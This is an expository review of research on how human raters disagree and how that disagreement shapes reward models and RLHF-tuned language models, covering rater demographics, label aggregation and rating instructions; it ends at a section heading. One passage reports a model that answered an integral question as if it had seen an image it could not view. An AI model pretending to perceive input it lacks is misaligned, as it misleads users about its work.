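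A panel of different models might detect divisions that a single judge misses. To test this, researchers would have to check whether the pairs that divide the models also divide people, and 21 selected cases are too few.

### Predicting a spread of scores

A developer can train a reward model to predict a range of opinions instead of looking for disagreement in the gap between two numbers. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this approach distributional preference learning. They designed it to deal with hidden context, their term for anything that influences a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. Hidden context includes a rater's norms, but also a bad mood, a misunderstanding and the instructions the rater followed.

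The value of a response a is u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, which varies from one label to the next. An ordinary reward model has to give each response a single score for all values of z, and it ranks responses by their Borda counts. A distributional reward model estimates how u(a, z) varies with z.

The simpler version outputs two numbers for each response, a mean μ and a variance v, which describe a bell-shaped (normal) distribution. To predict a choice, imagine drawing one score at random from each response's distribution and preferring the response with the higher draw. The probability is:

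P(A preferred to B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(v_A + v_B))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve like the logistic function. Training adjusts the means and variances to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. If A's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.25, A wins 92% of the time. If both variances are 4, A wins only 64% of the time.

One comparison can't determine the variances, because a mean difference of 0.25 with variances of 0.25 also gives 64%. The model needs data on how a response does against different opponents. Suppose a weak opponent has a mean of −2 and a strong one has a mean of 2, each with a variance of 0.25. A mediocre response with a mean of 0 and the same variance beats the weak opponent 99.8% of the time and almost never beats the strong one. A response with the same mean that some people love and others hate, with a variance of 16,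 beats the weak opponent 69% of the time and the strong one 31%. This unusually even record reveals the larger variance. If a dataset has only two responses per prompt, the network has to infer the variance from similar responses to other prompts.

The second version outputs a probability for each of a fixed set of possible scores. It can represent a distribution with two peaks, as when half of the raters think a response is excellent and the rest think it is terrible.

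Siththaranjan and colleagues first tried both models on artificial data. The options were numbers between 0 and 1. An option up to 0.8 had a value equal to its number, while a higher one was worth either twice its number or nothing, with equal probability. The models correctly predicted a wide spread of values for options above 0.8.

They then used a real dataset from Anthropic with two kinds of label. For half of the comparisons, raters had chosen the more helpful and honest response, and for the other half the more harmless one. The researchers pooled the two halves without telling the model which label was which. They measured the effect of hidden context with:

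r² = variance of the mean scores / (variance of the mean scores + average predicted variance)

The first term measures how much responses differ from one another on average, and the last measures how much opinions of a single response differ. An r² of 1 would mean that hidden context had no effect.

| Training labels | r², mean-and-variance model | r², model with fixed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
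| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both, pooled | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both models detected that pooling had added a conflict, but their estimates of its size differed. On the helpfulness labels alone, the first model attributed 11% of the variation to hidden context and the second 37%. An r² value is therefore useful for comparing datasets when the same kind of model is used for each, but not as an absolute measure of how much raters disagree.

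A developer can also use the predicted spread to make a chatbot more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues compared safe responses with harmful ones that users had obtained through jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. An ordinary reward model trained on the pooled labels scored the harmful response higher 25.1% of the time. The two distributional models did worse when the researchers ranked responses by mean score, at 30.5% and 32.1%. These rates fell to 20.3% and 13.4% when the researchers instead used the first percentile of each response's distribution, a value that 99% of the predicted scores exceed. Accuracy at judging helpfulness fell by two percentage points for the first model and stayed the same for the second.

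The conflict in this experiment was unusually easy to detect because it came from two sets of instructions, each covering half of the data, rather than from people who interpreted the same instructions through different norms. A norm held by one rater in ten would be harder to detect.

### Detecting real disagreement

Zhang and colleagues adapted the idea to labels from people who had the same task. Their mean-and-variance model predicts the full range of answers a rater can give, including ties and the strength of a preference. It does this in four steps:

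1. Predict a mean and a variance for each response.
2. Calculate the distribution of the difference between the two scores. Its mean is μ_A − μ_B, and its variance is v_A + v_B − 2ρ√(v_A × v_B). The correlation ρ is larger when more raters called the pair a tie, because people tend to judge similar responses alike.
3. Convert the difference into a label. A difference smaller than 0.5 in either direction is a tie, one from 0.5 to 1.5 is a slight preference, and anything larger is a significant preference.
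4. Compare the predicted probability of each label with the share of raters who chose it, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence as the loss.

The extra labels let the model distinguish indifference from conflict. Suppose the two means are equal. If the difference has a standard deviation of 0.3, the model predicts that 90% of raters will call the pair a tie. If the standard deviation is 2, it predicts that only 20% will call it a tie and 45% will significantly prefer one response, split evenly between the two. A Bradley–Terry model would predict an even split in both cases.

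The researchers flagged divided pairs by subtracting a multiple of the two standard deviations from the distance between the means. A lower result means the model predicts more division.

Their other model uses HelpSteer2's 1-to-5 scores. For each response, it predicts the probability that a rater will give each score, and measures disagreement by multiplying the probability of a 1 by the probability of a 5. If it predicts a 40% chance of a 1 and a 40% chance of a 5, the result is 0.16. If it predicts that everyone will give a 5, the result is 0. The result is also 0 if it predicts that half will give a 2 and half a 4, so the measure can miss milder splits.

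| Reward model | Accuracy, MultiPref | AUROC, MultiPref | Accuracy, HelpSteer2 | AUROC, HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley–Terry, all labels | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, earlier method | 53.3% | 0.549 | 57.4% | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, new method | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Five scores | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

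Accuracy here is how often the model scores the response a rater chose above the other. The "earlier method" is that of Siththaranjan and colleagues, which ignores ties and preference strength. The new version detected divided judgements better and was at least as accurate as the Bradley–Terry models.

The best AUROC, 0.648, is better than chance, but a model with that score would produce many false alarms. Suppose its division scores follow bell curves of equal width for divided and agreed pairs. A threshold that wrongly flags 20% of agreed pairs would then catch about 38% of divided ones. HelpSteer2's test set had 298 agreed pairs and 69 with significant preferences on both sides, so the model would flag about 60 agreed pairs and 26 divided ones. A developer could use the flags to decide where to buy more labels, but discarding every flagged pair would mostly remove agreed ones.

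The researchers used the five-score model to search WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, for prompts likely to divide people. For 21 of the 50 prompts that the model ranked highest, the benchmark compared a refusal with a response that complied, and its language-model judge preferred the compliant response every time. In one flagged request, the user linked to a picture of an integral. GPT-4 Turbo explained that it couldn't view images and scored 3, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered as if it had seen the picture and scored 8.

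Zhang and colleagues recommend removing such prompts from general benchmarks. That would stop a benchmark from penalising a developer's chosen refusal policy, but it would no longer measure how a model handles contested requests. The integral example is also a reason to read flagged prompts before removing them, because the judge's preference there looks more like a mistake than a choice between two reasonable policies.

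### Disputed labels at the border of hate speech

A model can learn how people divide only if the training data shows it, and a few votes per item may not be enough. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo, 2026) uses HateXplain, a dataset of about 20,000 social media posts. Three raters labelled each post as hateful, offensive or normal, and they disagreed about nearly half of the posts in the training data. In the test set, 42.6% of the disputed posts had votes only for "hateful" and "offensive", so the raters agreed that something was wrong with the post but not on how serious it was.

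The researchers interpret this as disagreement concentrated at one border between labels. However, their statistical test compares how often raters dispute posts with each majority label, not how often they dispute each border. The remaining 57.4% of disputed posts had at least one vote for "normal", so raters more often disagreed about whether a post was harmful at all.

They trained three classifiers based on BERT, the small model Lerner and colleagues also used for their fairness classifiers. One learned from majority labels and another from the share of votes for each label. The third had a separate output for each of 106 raters and averaged these outputs to make a prediction.

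| Trained on | Accuracy, agreed posts | Accuracy, disputed posts | Confidence in wrong answers at the hateful–offensive border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 0.710 |
| Shares of votes | 80.2% | 57.7% | 0.648 |
| Each rater's labels | 82.6% | 54.5% | 0.495 |

Keeping the minority votes made the classifiers less confident when they were wrong, which is useful if a company sends uncertain cases to a human moderator. It did not make them more accurate on disputed posts. Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers have to fix the problem when they collect labels, because none of the training methods tested in the study could fix it afterwards.

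The accuracy figures are weak evidence for that conclusion, because the majority label is also used to score the predictions. If 60% of a rater pool would call a post hateful and the rest offensive, the majority of a three-rater panel will label it hateful only 65% of the time. A classifier that always gave the pool's true majority view would be marked wrong on 35% of such posts. The figures also don't count correct predictions of the minority's view, and predicting that view was the purpose of modelling each rater separately.

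The dataset offers a rare check on carelessness, since raters highlighted the words that had influenced their decision. The researchers measured the overlap between two raters' highlights by dividing the number of words both had marked by the number either had marked. The average was 0.59 for raters who chose different labels at the border and 0.57 for those who chose the same one. Raters who disagreed seem to have noticed the same words and drawn different conclusions.

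That makes misreading less likely, but it doesn't establish a conflict of norms. Two people could condemn a post equally and differ only about what the word "hateful" means. Muhumuza and colleagues acknowledge that three raters per post are too few to distinguish a difference in raters' thresholds from noise, and that the dataset contains no demographic information about the raters. They did not test reward models, and describe the extension of their findings to RLHF as a hypothesis.

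### Who disagrees, and why?

Even if a reward model predicts the spread of scores accurately, a developer can't tell from the mean and variance which side is the minority. Suppose nine in ten raters value a response at 1 and the tenth values it at −9. The mean is 0 and the variance is 9. Both numbers are the same if nine in ten value it at −1 and the tenth at 9. In the first case a small group strongly objects to a popular response, while in the second a small group loves an unpopular one. A model that predicts a probability for each score can distinguish these cases, but it can't identify the people in the small group.

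The predicted spread also doesn't indicate whether the same raters dissented in different cases. Two seven-to-three splits can have the same predicted spread whether the same three people dissented both times, which would suggest a shared norm, or a different three dissented each time.

A wide spread also doesn't show why raters disagreed. They could hold opposing fairness norms, disagree about whether headings belong in a short answer, or have clicked at random. Siththaranjan and colleagues include all of these in hidden context, and they advise developers to manually examine the responses with the widest spreads.

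## How do the choice of raters and the handling of their ratings change the trained model?

Developers decide who rates the responses, what scale they use and how to combine their ratings, even when no one can tell from a reward model's scores who disagreed or why. Lerner and colleagues found no reliable link between a group's fairness judgements and what small classifiers learned from them, but those classifiers only labelled comments. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested how all three decisions affect language models that write responses.

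### Ratings from 1,095 people

The researchers recruited people in the United States and Germany through Prolific and kept 1,095 after removing about a quarter for rushing, failing attention checks or giving uniform answers. Each person read five prompts, each with one response, and rated those responses for toxicity, stereotypical gender bias, emotional awareness, sensitivity and helpfulness on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". This produced 27,375 ratings of 1,761 responses, with about three raters per response.

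All the prompts concerned gender, and some were hostile, such as one asking why Australian women are "so aggressive and stupid". The responses came from a small model without safety filtering. To vary the values in its answers, the researchers sometimes told it to answer as a Republican voter, a believer in patriarchy or an empathetic person.

Raters gave different ratings to about 85% of the responses, but this overstates the conflict because "agree" and "strongly agree" count as different ratings. The table shows every statistically significant difference between groups. An odds ratio below 1 means the group gave lower ratings than the group in brackets.

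| Group (compared with) | Quality rated | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Men (women) | Toxicity | 0.82 |
| Men (women) | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Sensitivity | 1.28 |
| Conservatives (liberals) | Emotional awareness | 1.27 |
| Black raters (white raters) | Sensitivity | 1.58 |
| Black raters (white raters) | Emotional awareness | 1.44 |
| Ages 51–60 (ages 18–30) | Helpfulness | 0.59 |

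Ali and colleagues made 70 such comparisons, and chance alone would produce about one difference as strong as these. Their regression included a separate term for each rater, a precaution the fairness survey lacked. The differences are still modest. The paper describes the first row as men rating responses 18% less toxic, but the 18% refers to odds. If a woman has a 40% chance of agreeing that a response is toxic, a similar man has a 35% chance.

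Raters in the same group often disagreed too. The researchers measured this with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. For toxicity, alpha ranged from 0.33 among conservatives to 0.44 among Black raters, so members of the same group disagreed 56% to 67% as much as they would have if their ratings had been randomly shuffled.

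### Models trained on one group's ratings

The researchers then used DPO to train seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on each group's ratings separately. Every group in a comparison supplied the same number of ratings. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, scored the trained models' responses for toxicity from 0 to 1 and judged whether each response was emotionally aware.

Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower for toxicity than those trained on men's. The share of responses that GPT-4o-mini judged emotionally aware was 4.9 percentage points higher when the training ratings came from liberals rather than conservatives, and 4.6 points higher when they came from white rather than Black raters.

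Conservative and Black raters had found the original responses more emotionally aware than liberal and white raters did, yet models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. GPT-4o-mini's scores may reflect a standard closer to that of white and liberal raters. Testing this would have required raters from each group to judge the trained models. Instead, two experts checked GPT-4o-mini's scores on 50 responses and agreed with them 85% of the time, which can't show whether the scores favour one group's standard.

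The consistency across seven models is also weaker evidence than it seems, because all seven learned from the same ratings, so an oddity in one group's data would affect every model. The 138 Black participants supplied only 690 ratings for each quality. If each group's 690 ratings covered a random selection of the 1,761 responses, each group would have rated about a third of them, and about two-thirds of the responses rated by one group would not have been rated by the other. Some of the difference between the models could therefore come from which responses each group happened to see. Training models on two random samples of raters with the same demographics would show how large a gap to expect by chance.

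### Finer scales

To test the effect of the rating scale, the researchers converted the five-point toxicity ratings into a three-point version ("disagree", "neutral" and "agree") and a binary version that dropped the neutral ratings. Compared with the untrained models, training on five-point ratings reduced toxicity by 0.242, training on three-point ratings by 0.225, and training on binary ratings by 0.198.

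Converting ratings to a coarser scale loses some preferences. A rater who strongly disagrees that one response is toxic, but only disagrees that another is, has ranked the two responses. On a binary scale the two ratings become the same, so the model has no preference to learn from. Dropping neutral ratings removes more data. Raters given only two options might also have answered differently, and converting their ratings later can't reproduce those answers.

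The advantage over the binary scale was statistically significant (p = 0.0141). The paper describes the much smaller advantage over the three-point scale as marginal but reports almost the same p-value for it (0.0140), so one of the figures may be a misprint.

### Five ways to handle disagreement

The same toxicity ratings were also used to compare methods of handling raters' labels. The table shows what each method would do if three raters scored a response 1, 2 and 5 on the five-point scale, and how much the method reduced toxicity.

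| Method | What remains of ratings 1, 2 and 5 | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Keep all ratings | 1, 2 and 5 | 0.242 |
| Average and round | 3 | 0.229 |
| Majority vote, with ties broken at random | 1, 2 or 5 | 0.158 |
| One rater at random | 1, 2 or 5 | 0.146 |
| Full consensus only | Nothing | 0.039 |

Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity 53% more than majority vote did. Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is informative, and that majority votes and consensus filters weaken alignment by suppressing minority views.

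Averaging the ratings did almost as well as keeping them all, which is hard to reconcile with the explanation that minority opinions improved the models. An average erases dissent, because ratings of 1, 3 and 5 become a 3, just as three ratings of 3 would. A developer would average ratings if disagreement were mostly noise, since the average of three independent errors has a third of the variance of a single error. The experiment fits the view that disagreement is mostly noise at least as well as the view that minority opinions helped.

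Majority vote may have done badly because there was often no majority. Two raters who give different ratings always tie, and three raters tie whenever all of them differ. The method then picks a rating at random, which helps explain why its result was so close to the result of choosing one rater at random. When an odd number of raters choose between two responses, they can't tie, so the 53% figure is weak evidence about developers who use that kind of vote.

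The methods also left different amounts of training data. Keeping every rating provided 5,475 judgements of toxicity. Averaging, voting and choosing one rater each left one judgement for each of the 1,761 responses, while requiring full consensus left only about 260. Consensus may have performed poorly because it left so little data. A fair test would compare it with training on 260 ratings chosen at random. Even so, the result suggests that discarding contested items, which Ghafouri and colleagues describe as usual practice, may make the trained model worse.

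None of this measured whether the models preserved minority norms. A model can score well on toxicity by following its strictest raters and ignoring everyone else. If a minority thought a blunt answer to a hostile question was fair, a model that reflected their view might score worse. Researchers could test whether keeping all the ratings protected dissenting views by asking the outvoted raters to judge each model's responses.

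Another experiment pooled ratings that followed different standards. Training on toxicity ratings alone reduced toxicity by 0.243, but adding ratings for emotional awareness shrank that reduction by about a third, to 0.159. The two standards can conflict, since raters who called a response emotionally aware also called it toxic 21% of the time. Emotional awareness rose by 0.084 with both sets of ratings and by 0.068 with the toxicity ratings alone, but the difference was not significant.

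The training algorithm affected toxicity more than the raters' identity did. With the same pooled labels, DPO reduced toxicity by 0.159, while group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which reinforces responses that score above the average of a batch, reduced it by only 0.020. This difference of 0.139 is about four times the difference between models trained on women's and men's ratings.

### What a broader pool changed

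Many preference labels come from a very small pool of raters, sometimes from inside the company, according to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026). For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited a wider pool of 1,500 raters, including samples from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly matched the census for age, ethnicity and gender. The raters talked to 21 language models, often about their values or a controversial subject, and scored up to four responses to their opening message on a scale from 1 to 100.

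The researchers then simulated different groups choosing one model for everybody. They repeatedly drew panels of 10 to 100 people, found the model each panel rated highest, and calculated how highly a wider population had rated that model.

Larger panels were less likely to make a poor choice. In the US sample, panels of 100 men tended to choose models that the population as a whole liked less than those chosen by representative panels of the same size. But panels of 100 white people chose models that the population as a whole liked more than those chosen by representative panels, while leaving non-white people worse off. This is probably because white people were the majority in the sample, so an all-white panel identified the majority's favourite more reliably. A developer who looked only at average satisfaction would have preferred the all-white panel to the representative one.

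No panel could choose a model that satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model in the US sample was people's first choice only 45% of the time when they saw it with three others. The simulation also involved choosing among finished models from 2023, not training new ones, so it shows who benefits from the choice of model but not how much a broader pool of raters changes what a model learns.

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses PRISM to compare raters selected by lot (sortition) with the full pool and the US sample. It treats any difference between two scores as a preference, so scores of 51 and 50 produce the same label as scores of 90 and 10.

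Recruiting raters from different demographic groups also changes little if the groups answer alike. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between actions that did or did not display a particular trait. People of different nationalities, ages and genders chose the trait at similar rates, so a developer has little reason to expect that rebalancing the pool would change the overall result.

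### Whose choices do reward models predict?

PRISM can also be used to test reward models that learned from other people. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025) did this for nine public reward models in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*. They converted each participant's ratings into pairs and counted how often the reward model put the two responses in the same order as the participant. The result is an agreement rate for each group:

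agreement rate = pairs ordered as the group's members ordered them / all pairs rated by the group

They measure unfairness as the difference between the highest and lowest agreement rates among the groups. The table shows this gap in percentage points for six of the nine characteristics they examined.

| Characteristic | Average gap across nine models | Smallest and largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Religion | 11.6 | 7.8–16.1 |
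| English proficiency | 7.7 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Location | 5.9 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 5.8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| Age | 3.7 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Gender | 2.5 | 0.8–5.6 |

The measure exaggerates differences when a characteristic has many small groups, because it compares only the highest and lowest groups. A group with 200 pairs and a true agreement rate of 60% could easily show a rate anywhere from 53% to 67% by chance. Religion has about ten groups, some of them small. For one reward model, a gap of 10.1 points between religions was not statistically significant (p = 0.22). For most of the other models the gap was highly significant, although the test treats pairs from the same person as independent.

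Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps may come from an uneven supply of raters around the world, but they don't have demographic data on the people whose ratings trained these reward models. A reward model may also do worse for a group that asks harder questions, since PRISM participants chose their own topics and Kirk and colleagues found that these choices differed somewhat between groups. A group's ratings would be harder to predict, too, if its members rated less consistently.

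Collecting more labels from people with unusual views may not help models predict them more accurately. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined models that predict individual raters' labels and found that they were more accurate for raters who agreed with others. The number of labels a rater had supplied made no significant difference to accuracy.

In a second test, Li and colleagues had language models such as GPT-4o answer controversial questions as a member of each group, then scored the answers with a reward model. Answers written from a US perspective averaged −5.30 and those from a Latin American perspective −6.10. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a gap of 0.80 corresponds to a 69% chance of preferring the US answer. Non-religious answers scored above those of every religion. However, the answers were language models' imitations of each group, so a low score may be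 deserved if the imitations were stereotyped or poorly written.

### A repair that equalises scores

The researchers also propose a repair called Fair Reward Modeling (FaRM). It takes pairs of these answers that a reward model scores very differently and trains the model to bring their scores together:

minimise: (1 − λ) · average of (r(x, a₁) − r(x, a₂))² + λ · ‖θ − θ₀‖²

Here a₁ and a₂ are answers from two groups' perspectives, θ are the reward model's parameters, and θ₀ are their original values. The second term limits how far the model changes, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. If λ were 0, the reward model could satisfy the objective by giving every response the same score.

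| | Gemma 2B before | Gemma 2B after | Llama 3B before | Llama 3B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap in agreement (points) | 5.9 | 3.4 | 5.5 | 3.1 |
| Chat | 94.4 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 81.8 |
| Difficult chat | 40.8 | 37.8 | 84.9 | 73.9 |
| Safety | 49.9 | 45.4 | 92.7 | 87.5 |
| Reasoning | 76.4 | 71.1 | 94.5 | 86.1 |

The gaps shrank by more than 40%, but accuracy on standard reward model tests fell by 3 to 11 percentage points. The researchers tried several values of λ and reported the best result on the test data, so the method would probably do somewhat worse on new data.

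A reward model that scored responses at random would agree with every group equally often, so a smaller gap in agreement between groups doesn't prove that the repair helped anyone. But Li and colleagues report that agreement rose for groups that the original models had served poorly, though it sometimes fell for others.

When norms conflict, equal scores also leave the starting model's leaning in place. If responses A and B to the moderator's question about Muslims and Lutherans had the same score, tuning would not change their relative odds. The chatbot would still be more likely to give whichever response was more likely before tuning, whatever the raters thought.

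### Responses that no rater gets to choose

Raters can choose only from the responses they are shown. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) give the example of a user who writes that they are struggling with a loss. Some people would prefer a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model produces only secular replies, the raters' choices can't reveal this difference, however diverse the raters are.

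To see how common the problem is, the researchers surveyed nationally representative samples totalling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among responses selected to express different values. Their choices varied widely within every country, but 21 language models answering the same prompts in English almost always gave responses favouring secular values and personal autonomy. The models' responses matched the preferences of only 41% of people.

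The researchers then tested whether training could overcome this. They had GPT-4o label which response to a PRISM prompt better expressed a chosen value, such as tradition, to simulate a pool of raters who all wanted the same thing. The fine-tuned models beat the original ones only about as often as chance would predict, even when the labeled responses came from 21 different models. On average, four responses sampled in the usual way from one model included a traditional one only 15% of the time.

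When the researchers asked one model to write four responses together that "represent diverse values", the share of sets with a traditional response rose to 60%. Fine-tuned models then expressed the chosen value better than the originals did about 70–90% of the time. GPT-4o both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the experiment shows that models can learn GPT-4o's standard from varied responses, but it doesn't show that people would see the same improvement.

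The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of choices by human raters in the same five countries. The table compares it with PRISM and with Anthropic's older dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness labels.

| | Anthropic | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Raters | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
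| Typical comparisons per rater | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Raters per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

Raters also explained 44% of their choices. Pooling all the labels would waste these explanations and much of the information in the overlap between raters. *PALMs* (2026) instead uses the dataset to train a separate model for each country, although this still pools all the raters within a country.

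### When a balanced pool changes the answer

*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) distinguishes a diverse pool of raters, which includes a wide range of people, from a representative one, in which groups appear in roughly the same proportions as in the population. It notes that reward models may not properly account for either. When ratings are combined into one score, the effect of changing the pool depends mainly on how evenly the raters are split.

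Suppose that women prefer response A 52% of the time and men 47%, a difference about as large as the one Ali and colleagues found for toxicity. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that gives A and B equally often, a model tuned on women's labels would give A 69% of the time, and one tuned on men's labels 23%. If 80% of women and 77% of men preferred A, both models would give A almost every time. Balancing the pool can therefore change which response the model usually gives when raters are closely split, but it makes almost no difference when clear majorities of both groups prefer the same one.

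A representative rater pool does little for a norm that is a minority view everywhere. Suppose three in ten users prefer B, but only one in ten raters does. A representative pool would raise B's share of the labels from 10% to 30%, but users would still almost never see B, as with the original seven-to-three split.

The developer could recruit more raters who favour B, but the model's answers would change abruptly near an even split in the labels. The model would give B 30% of the time if 48% of the labels favoured it. If 60% did, it would almost never give A, which seven in ten users prefer. Each contested question would need a different pool of raters. To protect a minority more consistently, the developer has to change how it combines the labels, for example by training for the worst-off group.

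## How do instructions change what raters report?

A developer can also change the labels by asking the same raters a different question. A rater who thinks it is fair to delete only the comment about Muslims may still choose response A if instructed to apply a policy of identical treatment. The label then reflects the policy rather than the rater's own norm.

### Asking for opinions or applying a standard

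*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of instruction. Descriptive instructions invite raters to give their own views, so the labels work like a detailed opinion survey. Prescriptive instructions ask raters to set their views aside and apply one written standard. A researcher studying how people differ over hate speech needs descriptive labels, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

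Disagreement between raters may reflect different beliefs under descriptive instructions, but under prescriptive instructions it means that someone misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate. Röttger and colleagues complain that most datasets are built without choosing between the two approaches, so the labels are neither a survey of opinion nor judgments based on one standard.

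To show the contrast, they randomly divided 60 Mechanical Turk workers in the UK into three groups, which all labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group said whether they personally felt a post was hateful. The second said whether it met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines and disregarding their own feelings. The control group answered the same question as the second group but had only a short definition, which required a post to be abusive and to target a protected group or its members.

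| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Own opinion | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Kappa measures only agreement beyond chance, so the opinion group's figures imply that raters would have agreed about 67% of the time by chance. Raters who gave their own views therefore agreed only slightly more often than if they had assigned the same mix of labels at random.

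The second and third groups answered the same question, so the higher agreement came from the detailed guidelines, not the word "criteria". Raters given only a short definition still had to decide what counted as abusive, and they seem to have relied on their own views.

The researchers chose posts that had divided an earlier panel of three, so raters would probably agree more often on ordinary posts. The researchers did not ask the group with guidelines for its own opinions, but they assigned people to groups at random, so that group's private views were probably about as divided as the first group's.

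### Judging features and judging violations

A developer with a written rule can either ask raters whether an item breaks it, or ask them about the facts the rule depends on and work out the verdict from their answers. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging facts, judging norms* that the two approaches produce different labels.

The researchers wrote four fictional codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a building's rules on dogs and a forum's comment policy. An item broke a code if it had any of three features, such as a high sugar content in a meal. For each code, they collected 2,000 images or texts and had 20 Mechanical Turk workers judge every item under each of two conditions.

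In one condition, workers said whether each of the three features was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers recorded a violation if a worker reported any of them. In the other condition, workers read the rule, said whether the item broke it and selected the features that justified their verdict. Balagopalan and colleagues call the labels from the first condition "descriptive", but these labels concern the item's features, whereas the descriptive labels in the hate speech experiment concern the rater's opinion of the item.

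The two methods should logically give the same result, but the questions about features produced more violations. With these questions, the average share of workers whose answers implied a violation was less than 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. The difference was statistically significant for 3.5% of individual comments, 37.8% of individual meals, and 63% of the meals whose features were in dispute.

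Part of the gap could come from combining three answers. If a worker wrongly reports each of three absent features 5% of the time, the chance of wrongly recording a violation is 1 − 0.95³, or 14%. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because workers who judged the rule also reported 11 of the 12 individual features less often. However, these workers selected features as reasons for their verdict, so those who found no violation may have had little reason to select any.

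The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because workers who judged features lacked context. They gave another group that context, for example by saying that the clothes were for an office or school, but the gap remained for all four codes. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a wrong verdict could harm someone. The results fit this explanation, but the experiment did not test it directly.

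To see whether the difference carried over to trained models, Balagopalan and colleagues trained image and text classifiers on each set of labels and tested both against people's direct judgements of whether the rule was broken. Classifiers trained on the feature labels were less accurate and more likely to report violations that people did not see. The drop in accuracy was about as large as that from adding 20–40% label noise or removing 50–95% of the data.

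This comparison favours classifiers trained on direct judgements, because such judgements also define the correct answer. Balagopalan and colleagues defend that choice by arguing that the aim is to reproduce human verdicts. They did not test reward models, but the risk is similar. A developer who asks raters whether a response contains a stereotype, then treats every "yes" as a breach of its fairness policy, may train a stricter chatbot than a developer who asks directly whether the response breaches the policy.

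### Four questions about the same responses

Suppose 100 raters compare responses A and B to the moderator's question about Muslims and Lutherans, and 60 of them think A is fairer. But the company's policy lets moderators delete a comment about a vulnerable group and keep a matching comment about another group. The table uses invented numbers to show how the raters might answer four versions of the rating question.

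| Question | Share choosing A | What the average measures | What a dissenting answer may mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which response do you prefer? | 50% | How often these raters like A better, for any reason | A different norm, or a taste for a clearer or shorter answer |
| Which response is fairer? | 60% | How these raters divide over fairness | A different norm, or a different view of whether the comments are alike |
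| Which would most people call fairer? | 95% | How many raters expect A to be the majority view | A wrong guess |
| Which does this policy require? | 5% | How many raters think the policy supports A | A misreading, or a gap in the policy |

The first figure is lower than the second because ten raters who think A is fairer still prefer B, which is better written. With the tuning settings from the earlier 60–40 example, tuning on answers to the first question would leave A at 50%, while tuning on answers to the second would raise it to 98%.

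A minority view can disappear completely under the third question. If 60% of people think A is fairer and every rater knows this, all 100 raters will choose A, including the 40 who disagree. Asking raters to estimate the percentage who prefer A would preserve the split, because well-informed raters would answer 60%.

The second question is the hardest to interpret. Steve Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* distinguishes raters who provide evidence about a fact from raters who have authority because they represent the public. If fairness has a correct answer that most raters tend to recognise, a majority vote is a reasonable way to find it. If the raters instead represent the public, the developer needs a separate argument for letting the majority decide.

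Raters who apply company policy stand in for the developer, who can overrule them, so agreement between raters is a sensible check on quality. Coyne argues that it's the wrong check when raters are supposed to express the range of views in a population, since a good sample of a divided public should disagree.

Many instructions don't make clear which question raters should answer. One rater may think about company policy, another about public opinion and a third about their own values. If a quarter of the raters answered each question in the table, A would get 52.5% of the labels. The pool would look almost evenly divided over fairness, but the figure would not be a valid answer to any of the four questions.

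One experiment suggests that even a small change to the instructions can also affect what a system learns. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers changed only the question that people answered when giving preferences, wording it to favour one of two assumptions about how people judge behaviour. Reward functions learned under the matching assumption led to near-optimal behaviour more often than those learned from answers to a neutral question. The experiment did not concern fairness.

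### What companies tell their raters

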